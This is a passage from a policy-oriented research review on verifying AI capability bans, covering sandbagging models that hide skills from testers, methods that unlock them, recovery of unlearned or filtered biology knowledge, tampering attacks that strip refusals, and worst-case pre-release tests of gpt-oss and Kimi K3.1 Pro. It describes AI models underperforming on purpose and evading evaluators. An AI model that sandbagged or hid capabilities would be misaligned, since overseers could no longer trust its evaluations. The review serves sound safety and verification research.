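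These false alarms matter less for a capability ban than they did in the game, but they matter a great deal if the charge is deception. Nobody hid anything in Baobab, yet a single example raises its score by 10 points, and that gain counts under a rule about worst-case capability whatever the reason for it. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging before they test for dangerous capabilities, because they found it easier to remove than to detect.

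Two negative results from these experiments would matter to anyone writing a test procedure. Training the models to comply with harmful requests lowered most of their scores and raised none, so a model may still be sandbagging after a tester removes its refusals. Cedar improved on most tests after training on almost any other test, but Oak's hacking score barely moved unless the training example was a hacking challenge. This means a developer who hides only the banned skill can defeat a tester who has no demonstration of that skill.

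The game does not provide error rates that a treaty could use. There was only one blue team, and all four sandbagging models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers tested several methods, including adding random noise to the weights, only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so good results from those methods do not show that the blue team could have won with them. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against probes, a restriction that a cheating developer would not follow.

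### Changing activations to unlock a model

Hofstätter and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* that fine-tuning could unlock hidden capabilities but adding a fixed vector to a model's activations could not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) later showed in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that a different kind of edit can unlock them.

They ran a locked model on about 40 questions, once with the password and once without, and recorded its activations each time. At each layer, the difference between the average honest recording and the average sandbagging one gives a direction, *v*, scaled to length 1. A model's position along this direction indicates whether it is holding back. When the model next runs without the password, the edit replaces its position with the honest average, *t*, and leaves everything else alone:

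*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t* *v*,

where *h* is the layer's activations before the edit and *h*′ is the result. An automated search chooses about five layers at which to do this.

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was +68. As the researchers moved the model from locked to honest, its accuracy stayed low until about +31, 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero would fall well short of that point. This kind of threshold explains why weaker interventions had so often failed.

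Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%, and an edit along a random direction recovered essentially nothing. In two of the models, grafting worked almost as well with two to five pairs of recordings as with 40. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked hazardous biology knowledge, so a tester could find the direction using harmless material.

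Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, offered an explanation of where such an edit works. In their account, early layers build up a signal that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. The edit must be made after the signal is complete, or it gets overwritten, but before the answer is determined. A single edit at the right layer recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

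Both papers found that recovery is limited when a locked model has had further training that disrupts its internal activity whenever the password is missing. On the hardened models that Le and colleagues built, grafting left performance slightly worse than before (−11% of the gap recovered), and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The models still had the capability, since the password restored it.

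They also tried grafting on a hardened model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The model seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged by its choice of answer letter. But when it wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%. A tester who relied on multiple-choice scores would have reported a capability that the altered model could hardly use.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied how a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, work together. They built a network by linking heads whose outputs rose and fell together, then sorted the heads into groups. When they told four models to underperform, the links within groups became sparser in every model under all four grouping methods. Rewording an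 honest instruction had a smaller effect.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model told to underperform, this raised accuracy on exam questions from 24% to 53%, whereas switching off random heads left it at about 22%. Across the four models, accuracy when answering honestly fell by at most 1.25 points. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the change in the network causes sandbagging. Their intervention shows that these heads are useful targets, but the lost links may only be a symptom.

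### Testing without an honest reference

Grafting and the attention-head method both depend on knowing how the model behaves when it isn't hiding the capability. Researchers in a laboratory can find this out by entering the password. An inspector who had the password could enter it instead of using these methods, but without it, the inspector may never see the model's full ability on the subject.

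Le and colleagues found that grafting recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous questions when they used a few password recordings made on school science, but only about 28% when they estimated the direction without the password. A direction taken from another kind of sandbagging, in which models were told to underperform, recovered roughly nothing in models that had been trained to underperform.

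Tan and colleagues fully unlocked even hardened models by storing the activations that the password produces and inserting them into later runs. They report that the exact wording of the password matters surprisingly little. But the method needs activations recorded with a password, so it offers little help with a model whose trigger is unknown or is not a password.

Niyigaba and colleagues approximated the model's honest activity by writing the first words of its answer, which committed it to giving the correct one. On two password-locked Mistral models, adjusting the attention heads they found this way, with a little training, gave accuracies of about 52%, against 28% and 18% for full fine-tuning. However, starting the answer for the model had by itself given 57% and 50%. The method depended on the locks being weak against a simple prompt. If a model ignored the prompt, the method would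 have no honest activity to use for comparison.

The blue team in the auditing game used a different model as its reference and was misled, because even honest models respond differently to the same prompts. Fine-tuning doesn't need an honest recording, but it does need a correct demonstration or at least a way to grade answers. All of these methods therefore need some sample of good performance. A demonstration is probably the easiest to get for tasks that people already do well, but testers may have neither a demonstration nor an honest recording for an attack or a pathogen that no expert could produce.

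### Whether an internal signal could prove a breach

Fine-tuning produces a score that can be compared with a threshold, and any other laboratory with the weights and the training examples can repeat the test. The main objection is that the tester may have taught the model the skill. One demonstration can hardly teach a broad subject, but it was enough to teach a model to play a winning game of noughts and crosses.

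Grafting answers this objection better. It writes the same few values into the model for every question, so it can't supply the answers to questions that weren't used to design the edit. If accuracy on those questions jumps from near chance to near perfect, the model must already have had the knowledge. A successful graft is stronger evidence of a latent capability than successful fine-tuning. But a failed graft is weaker evidence of absence than failed fine-tuning, because the tester may have lacked a good reference or the model may have been hardened.

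Reading activations without changing them proves much less. The direction that Le and colleagues found was similar for school science and hazardous biology, so it shows that a model is withholding something but not what. A model could produce the same signal while withholding what little ability it has in a subject. The signal also depends on the origin of the sandbagging. When they used it to rank sandbagging and honest runs, it put the sandbagging run higher almost every time on a new subject, but only about 42% of the time when the sandbagging had a different origin, which is worse than chance.

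An internal signal alone therefore could not prove that a model had reached a capability threshold. It could justify further testing, which would be useful when testers have limited time. If the blue team had taken Cedar's probe scores seriously, it would have known which model to fine-tune first. A treaty might also require a developer to hand over training records when a signal is high, without treating the signal as a finding of guilt.

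The Beijing red line against systems that consistently mislead their regulators is different, because a deception probe would measure something relevant to it. But Baobab's double negatives set off the same probe, so a government that relied on the probe alone would eventually accuse an honest developer.

### Planted hiding and hiding that arises in training

All the password locks are artificial, and they may be unusually easy to open. Each lock follows one simple rule, usually added by fine-tuning that makes only shallow changes to a model that already works well. To test this concern, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that were locked after training. It still took few examples, but the models had only 18 million parameters and were learning a toy task.

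Hiding that arose in ordinary training might depend on context in more complicated ways. A model might do well during a tester's training and underperform again afterwards. Ryd and colleagues found that their method fails in this way if the model can distinguish training from deployment. Taylor and colleagues add that a model might perform badly so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward. They also see a reason for hope, because today's models may have to reason in writing about when and how to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning.

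Le and colleagues studied a slightly more natural form of hiding. They used rewards, without a password, to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. When the model wrote free-form answers, the suppression was spread over many words, and in three of four usable runs no edit recovered the capability without spoiling the text.

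The little evidence available suggests that hiding researchers did not plant is not necessarily harder to undo than hiding they did. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a 120-billion-parameter Mistral model that was underperforming without instructions to do so, and this restored its full performance. When Le and colleagues tried noise on their eleven password-locked models, it recovered at most 3% of the performance gap. One case cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that a method's results on planted locks may overstate or understate how well it works on unplanted hiding.

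A developer that wanted to get a banned model past inspectors could train it to underperform, much as the red team did with Cedar. The experiments are fairly realistic for that case, but they make the inspectors' task too easy, because such a developer could also try to make the model resist fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues did not attempt.

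## Experiments on recovering capabilities that were removed or never taught

A password-locked model still has its hidden capability. A developer who wanted to obey a capability ban would instead try to remove the capability or keep the model from learning it. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, while data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data. For an existing model, unlearning takes much less computation, because filtering would require retraining from scratch. Once the weights are public, though, anyone can try to undo either.

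### Unlearning hazardous biology

Che and colleagues recovered hazardous biology from 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model, produced with eight unlearning methods. Most of these methods train the model on both hazardous and harmless text, aiming to impair its handling of hazardous material while keeping everything else intact. Gradient difference, the simplest, trains the model to get worse at predicting hazardous text. RMU pushes the activations produced by hazardous text towards a random direction, and representation rerouting pushes them away from their original directions. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. For each method, Che and colleagues saved eight versions at different stages, and they added one that TAR's inventors had published.

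The researchers measured the remaining capability with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions are a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a model that answers them well may not be able to help anyone make a weapon.

The table shows, for each method, the version that best combined forgetting biology with keeping other abilities. The last column gives a score for the quality of the model's longer written answers.

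| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
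| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Representation rerouting resisted input attacks but not tampering attacks. It cut the model's score from 70% to 26%, and the model still wrote almost as well as the original. The best of five input attacks raised the score to only 28%, but the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 66%, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss.

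Each fine-tuning run took at most 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, and it had severely damaged the model's fluency. Gradient difference did the same damage but did not resist fine-tuning, so damaging a model does not guarantee that its knowledge is gone.

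Some of these scores probably overstate the models' knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so part of the recovery could be in skill at multiple-choice tests. But that strategy alone can't produce a score of 66%, and the fine-tuning used biology papers rather than test questions. All the versions also came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

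### Recovering facts that the tester did not supply

The biology papers might have taught the models something, even in a few training steps. Deeb and Roger devised a test that largely rules this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). The tester lists facts that the developer claims to have removed, chosen so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the others. The tester randomly splits the list into two sets, *T* and *V*, retrains the model on *T*, and asks it about *V*.

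Suppose the facts are the dates of historical events, and *V* includes the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Retraining the model on the dates of several hundred other events does not teach it whether the right year is 1948 or 1949. If the model now answers correctly across the whole of *V*, the dates must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only removed its general tendency not to produce them.

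Earlier tests retrained a model on the material it was supposed to have lost and counted the steps until its score recovered, but no one could say how many steps separated recovering old knowledge from learning it again. Deeb and Roger retrain on *T* and test on *V*. They can retrain for as long as they like because nothing in *T* reveals the answers to *V*.

They used 628 facts for *T* and 157 for *V*, and worked mainly with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They tried RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from 20th-century history, general exam subjects, and WMDP after they had taken out overlapping questions. Their measure is

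recovery rate = *A*ᵤ ÷ *A*₀,

where *A*ᵤ is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining on *T*, and *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy on *V* after the same retraining. For knowledge that the model had picked up in its initial training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. A model that had truly forgotten everything would not score zero, because it would still guess one answer in four. If the original scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%.

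As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on *V* never rose above 31.2%, close to chance. The historical dates are also good evidence against the longest-answer trick, since every 20th-century year has four digits.

The test can uncover capabilities hidden in fairly intricate ways. In one experiment, researchers taught a model people's birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of those birth years and keep the others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell to 35%. Retraining the model on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

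A low score on *V* proves much less than a high one. If a developer hid each fact in a different part of the model, Deeb and Roger would expect retraining on some facts to leave others hidden. Two of their three unlearning methods also had recovery rates below 35% on birth years they had added by fine-tuning. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, making them easier to remove. Researchers who test unlearning only on such facts may overestimate how well it works.

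The test also needs facts that are independent of each other. Nobody can split a skill such as writing code or running a cyberattack into two unrelated halves. For red lines on such skills, an inspector could use the method to look for the underlying knowledge but would need another test for the skill itself.

### Safeguards on other open models

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to harden open models against tampering, but each team has tended to choose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) used a common test, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, much as a determined adversary would.

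This experiment tested the removal of refusals rather than the recovery of removed knowledge. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under the most harmful attack found for it, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. Shorter searches for attacks on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached scores of 0.88 and 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the models' refusals.

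Without the condition about the general exam, the search produced models that complied with harmful requests but had lost most of their ability. One Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks dangerous because it scores high on compliance, but it would be little use to a criminal. A test for a capability ban has to check that the answers are correct, because scoring how specific and convincing they are doesn't show that.

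None of the hardened models both resisted the attacks and remained usable. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR version scored about 18% on the exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and full-strength attacks defeated these defences too.

According to a review of defences against fine-tuning, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best ones usually last several hundred when outside teams attack them. An inspectorate should therefore not rely on a developer's claim that its safeguards are durable.

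### Filtering the training data

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for controlling training data because knowledge is so hard to remove once a model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues had tried this in August 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious keywords, 8% to 9% of the total. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

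They also trained an unfiltered model of the same design for comparison. The filtered models did about as well on general tests but much worse on WMDP-Bio. When they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the unfiltered model withstood after representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking.

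A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence about what was in the weights. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. This quickly made rerouting ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles can't have taught the rerouted model virology, so it must have had the knowledge already, while the filtered models apparently had none to recover.

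Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Rerouting made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

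O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect the fine-tuning data to be harder to obtain. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly hazardous instructions would need rarer expertise. Their models were also weak for their size, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. They accept that a better attack would probably recover more.

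### Later tests of filtering

For controlled experiments in 2026, researchers trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on filtered data. These are much smaller than gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open models whose training data OpenAI and Moonshot have filtered. Several teams trained a series of models of increasing size, which gives some idea of what would happen at full scale.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical words and phrases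 instead left it about as good as an unfiltered one trained with one 7,000th of the computation.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They also tried an alternative to filtering, in which the model learns subjects such as virology largely in separate modules. A developer can keep a module for trusted users and delete it from the published copy. Without the module, the model resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as a filtered model. They expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the ability from either model.

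Results on how hard filtering is to undo are much less consistent. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing the finer kind took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. The model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on about 3,000 times as much text.

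The models differ in size and subject, but much of this discrepancy probably comes from the choice of test. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style, whereas a model needs facts to do well on WMDP-Bio. A regulator could therefore make the same filtered model look fragile or robust by choosing one test or the other, though the test of facts is more relevant to a capability ban.

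Glarou and Jaggi got much more resistance by interrupting training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance*, and it uses that paper's published models. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, then fine-tuned it on WMDP-Bio questions. After 293 steps it answered 69% of the training questions correctly, the same as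 the unfiltered model. Without the rewriting, the filtered model reached 58.5%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

That goes somewhat further than their results, because the models may simply have memorised the training questions. On questions they had not seen, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. With three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance or to the missing knowledge. The runs were also far shorter than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues do show that slow recovery proves little about what a model knows, since somebody can change the speed of recovery without changing the knowledge.

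For a modification budget, the price of recovering a capability is more useful than the number of training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict sequences of amino acids instead of words. This made the models worse at viral proteins and left the rest of their performance largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

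Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as roughly what full recovery takes, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes the attacker has suitable data. Data on viral proteins is easy to get because the sequences are in a public database. Practical instructions for making a weapon are harder to find in one place, and an attacker who had them would need the model less.

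### Verdicts on unlearned and filtered models

Suppose a treaty bans models that can score 60% on WMDP-Bio, and its modification budget allows 16 steps of fine-tuning on 128 biology papers. The Llama model with representation rerouting would be in breach, because it reaches 66% with that fine-tuning. Its developer would have a weak case for objecting that the tester had taught it biology, because Wikipedia articles were enough to undo representation rerouting in *Deep Ignorance*.

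The RMU version reaches 57%, which does not prove a breach. This result is odd because the RMU version came from the same original model, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU was supposed to have removed. Inspectors could avoid it by requesting and testing the model from before unlearning, which scores 70% without tampering. Inspectors should presume that an unlearned model still has the original's knowledge until a developer shows otherwise.

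A well-filtered model would probably pass at this budget. It might fail if the budget grew to 300 million tokens of specialist text, but then the tester would have supplied the knowledge, so the model would still comply with a rule that counts only latent capabilities. It would breach a rule about worst-case capability, as would most other models of similar general ability, since they could learn from the same text. Comparing the filtered model with a baseline model would show that publishing it had given attackers nothing new.

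The treaty would also have to say whether documents in the prompt count towards the budget. If they do, a model could break a ban on biological knowledge just by understanding the papers it is given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper can also read it themselves, so the model gives them limited extra help. This argument is weaker for a model that can find and combine hundreds of papers, an ability that a test with one abstract per question does not measure.

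An inspector may not know whether a developer filtered the data or trained the model to suppress what it had learned. If held-out facts don't come back after retraining on other facts, the model may never have learned them, or the suppression may be unusually strong. The speed at which the model then learns them cannot show which is true. The training data would be better evidence, although a model might still infer some hazardous facts from permitted biology. Publishing the weights does not reveal that data, so a developer that had filtered carefully would have good reason to disclose its training records too.

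## Developers' worst-case tests before releasing weights

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or models that were already public. A developer that publishes a large model can't take the weights back if someone later makes the model dangerous. Before publishing it, though, the developer can try to make the model dangerous in its own tests.

Earlier developers rarely reported running worst-case tests before releasing a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that reports on recent open models estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure only the released version, so they miss what other people could turn it into. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues, who work at the company, fine-tuned the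 model to be as harmful as they could make it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

### The adversary OpenAI assumed

The study's hypothetical adversary understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since an adversary who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The computing budget is therefore for modifying an existing model, and it is at least 10,000 times the $100 that Maiwald and colleagues gave as a ceiling on the cost of undoing data filtering.

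The testers were also better equipped than most adversaries would be, because they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and some of its private data. This strengthens Redwood Research's argument for treating such tests as an upper limit on what outsiders could achieve, at least for a while.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to use this budget even when a government is worried mainly about amateurs. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework jointly. It sorts potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors with as much data and computing power as a developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download.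 The budget for a test of what amateurs could do should therefore include the work that more skilled people have already done and shared.

Wallace and colleagues first removed gpt-oss's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then prepared it separately for biology and for cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that further fine-tuning would not help much. This omission was reasonable for one company deciding about one model, but a treaty with a red line on self-improvement would need a test for it.

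### Results in biology

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on questions from public and internal collections. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, its weakest area in early trials. One of the public collections was WMDP, so an inspectorate that allowed this kind of training would have to keep its own test questions secret.

The largest change came on a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused every question, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who had only the released model's score could not have told how well it was able to answer the questions. However, the modified model may have outscored the experts partly by writing more than they would, because an automatic grader marked the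 answers against detailed lists of points.

The modified model was still worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training specifically for that skill. The other comparisons were with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3).

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against the open models |
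|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a threat | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | Below | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, on four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

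Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Removing refusals revealed knowledge that the model already had. The browser's contribution is harder to classify because it lets the model look up facts that are not in its weights, which raises the same question for a modification budget as supplying documents in a prompt. If the open web counts, the same weights could become more dangerous whenever somebody posts a new paper.

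OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. To see whether the halving had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full amount. Once they had trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well in biology. By contrast, filtering had a large effect in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues removed all the documents they flagged. Half of the biology papers probably still contain most of the important facts.

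### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to combine many steps into a complete operation.

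The training achieved very little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

Removing refusals and using a browser had both helped in biology, but neither helped here. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused a question on these tests. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

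The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking. More training on hacking puzzles could do little to fix them, but better software around the model might help by tracking its progress and dividing the work among several copies. Wallace and colleagues used only simple software of this kind and cite earlier studies in which more elaborate systems improved performance. A modification budget for cyberattacks should therefore cover the software around a model as well as changes to its weights.

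They also projected that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker searching published source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

### How much the gpt-oss study proves

OpenAI chose most of the tests, did the fine-tuning, interpreted the scores and then decided whether to release its own model. SecureBio provided the main outside check, and its results were less reassuring. The modified model scored level with o3 on SecureBio's tests but below o3 on OpenAI's own.

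Wallace and colleagues tried to answer two questions, and the study's weaknesses affect the answers differently. On the first, how dangerous gpt-oss could become, the errors are likely to make the model look safer than it is. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. Like all such scores, theirs are lower bounds, although few outsiders in 2025 could have made as serious an attempt.

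The second question was how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The researchers did not give rival models the same fine-tuning. They got around the rivals' refusals on the threat questions by sampling many answers and by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. They also used a commercial search product as a stand-in for DeepSeek R1 with a browser. These shortcuts probably made the rivals look weaker than they were and gpt-oss look like a bigger advance. Since OpenAI wanted to show that its model added little, a bias in this direction makes its finding of a small marginal risk more believable.

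Although gpt-oss is weaker than o3, its release may still have given attackers something new. For biology, OpenAI compared it with a private version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what a persistent person might get out of the public version. That person would have to defeat o3's safeguards while OpenAI could watch and close the account, whereas nobody can watch or cut off a user of gpt-oss.

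The comparison with o3 connects gpt-oss to an absolute standard, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If the researchers had compared gpt-oss only with ChatGPT Agent, a lower score would have done little to show that gpt-oss was below High.

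Wallace and colleagues also warn that measuring each open model against a moving baseline could let capabilities rise gradually to a dangerous level. In their paper, gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by about 4 points on SecureBio's tests. If every new model beat the best existing one by 4 points, five releases would raise the score by 20 points, and each developer could truthfully say that its model had changed very little.

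### Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. The model has about 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. In the announcement on its Kimi website, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November, and they are now public.

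Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both, kept ordinary programming tasks, and measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

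In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also reported Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and a rival open model. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

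Moonshot has not published the test, but all four percentages fit a set of 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, which could easily be chance. The improvement over Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even at face value, the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Maier rightly calls 81% high for a model that anyone can download. Still, the comparison is useful because few developers have published results with and without a safety measure on a model of this size.

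Moonshot measured the model it was going to release, whereas OpenAI measured what an adversary could make from its model, so Moonshot's test was not a worst-case test. The 90.5% version gives some idea of what an attacker could regain by putting the missing training back. An attacker who used data chosen for hacking might go further, since Moonshot's version had picked up the skill mostly as a by-product of learning to program. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the skill fine-tuning restores. The joint government study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered the older model.

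Moonshot's justification relies on a limit that rises whenever the best closed models improve, which is the problem OpenAI's researchers warned about. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If a closed model crossed a red line in January, a developer following this principle could release an open model with the same ability in April. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance in checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

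### Which developers report worst-case tests

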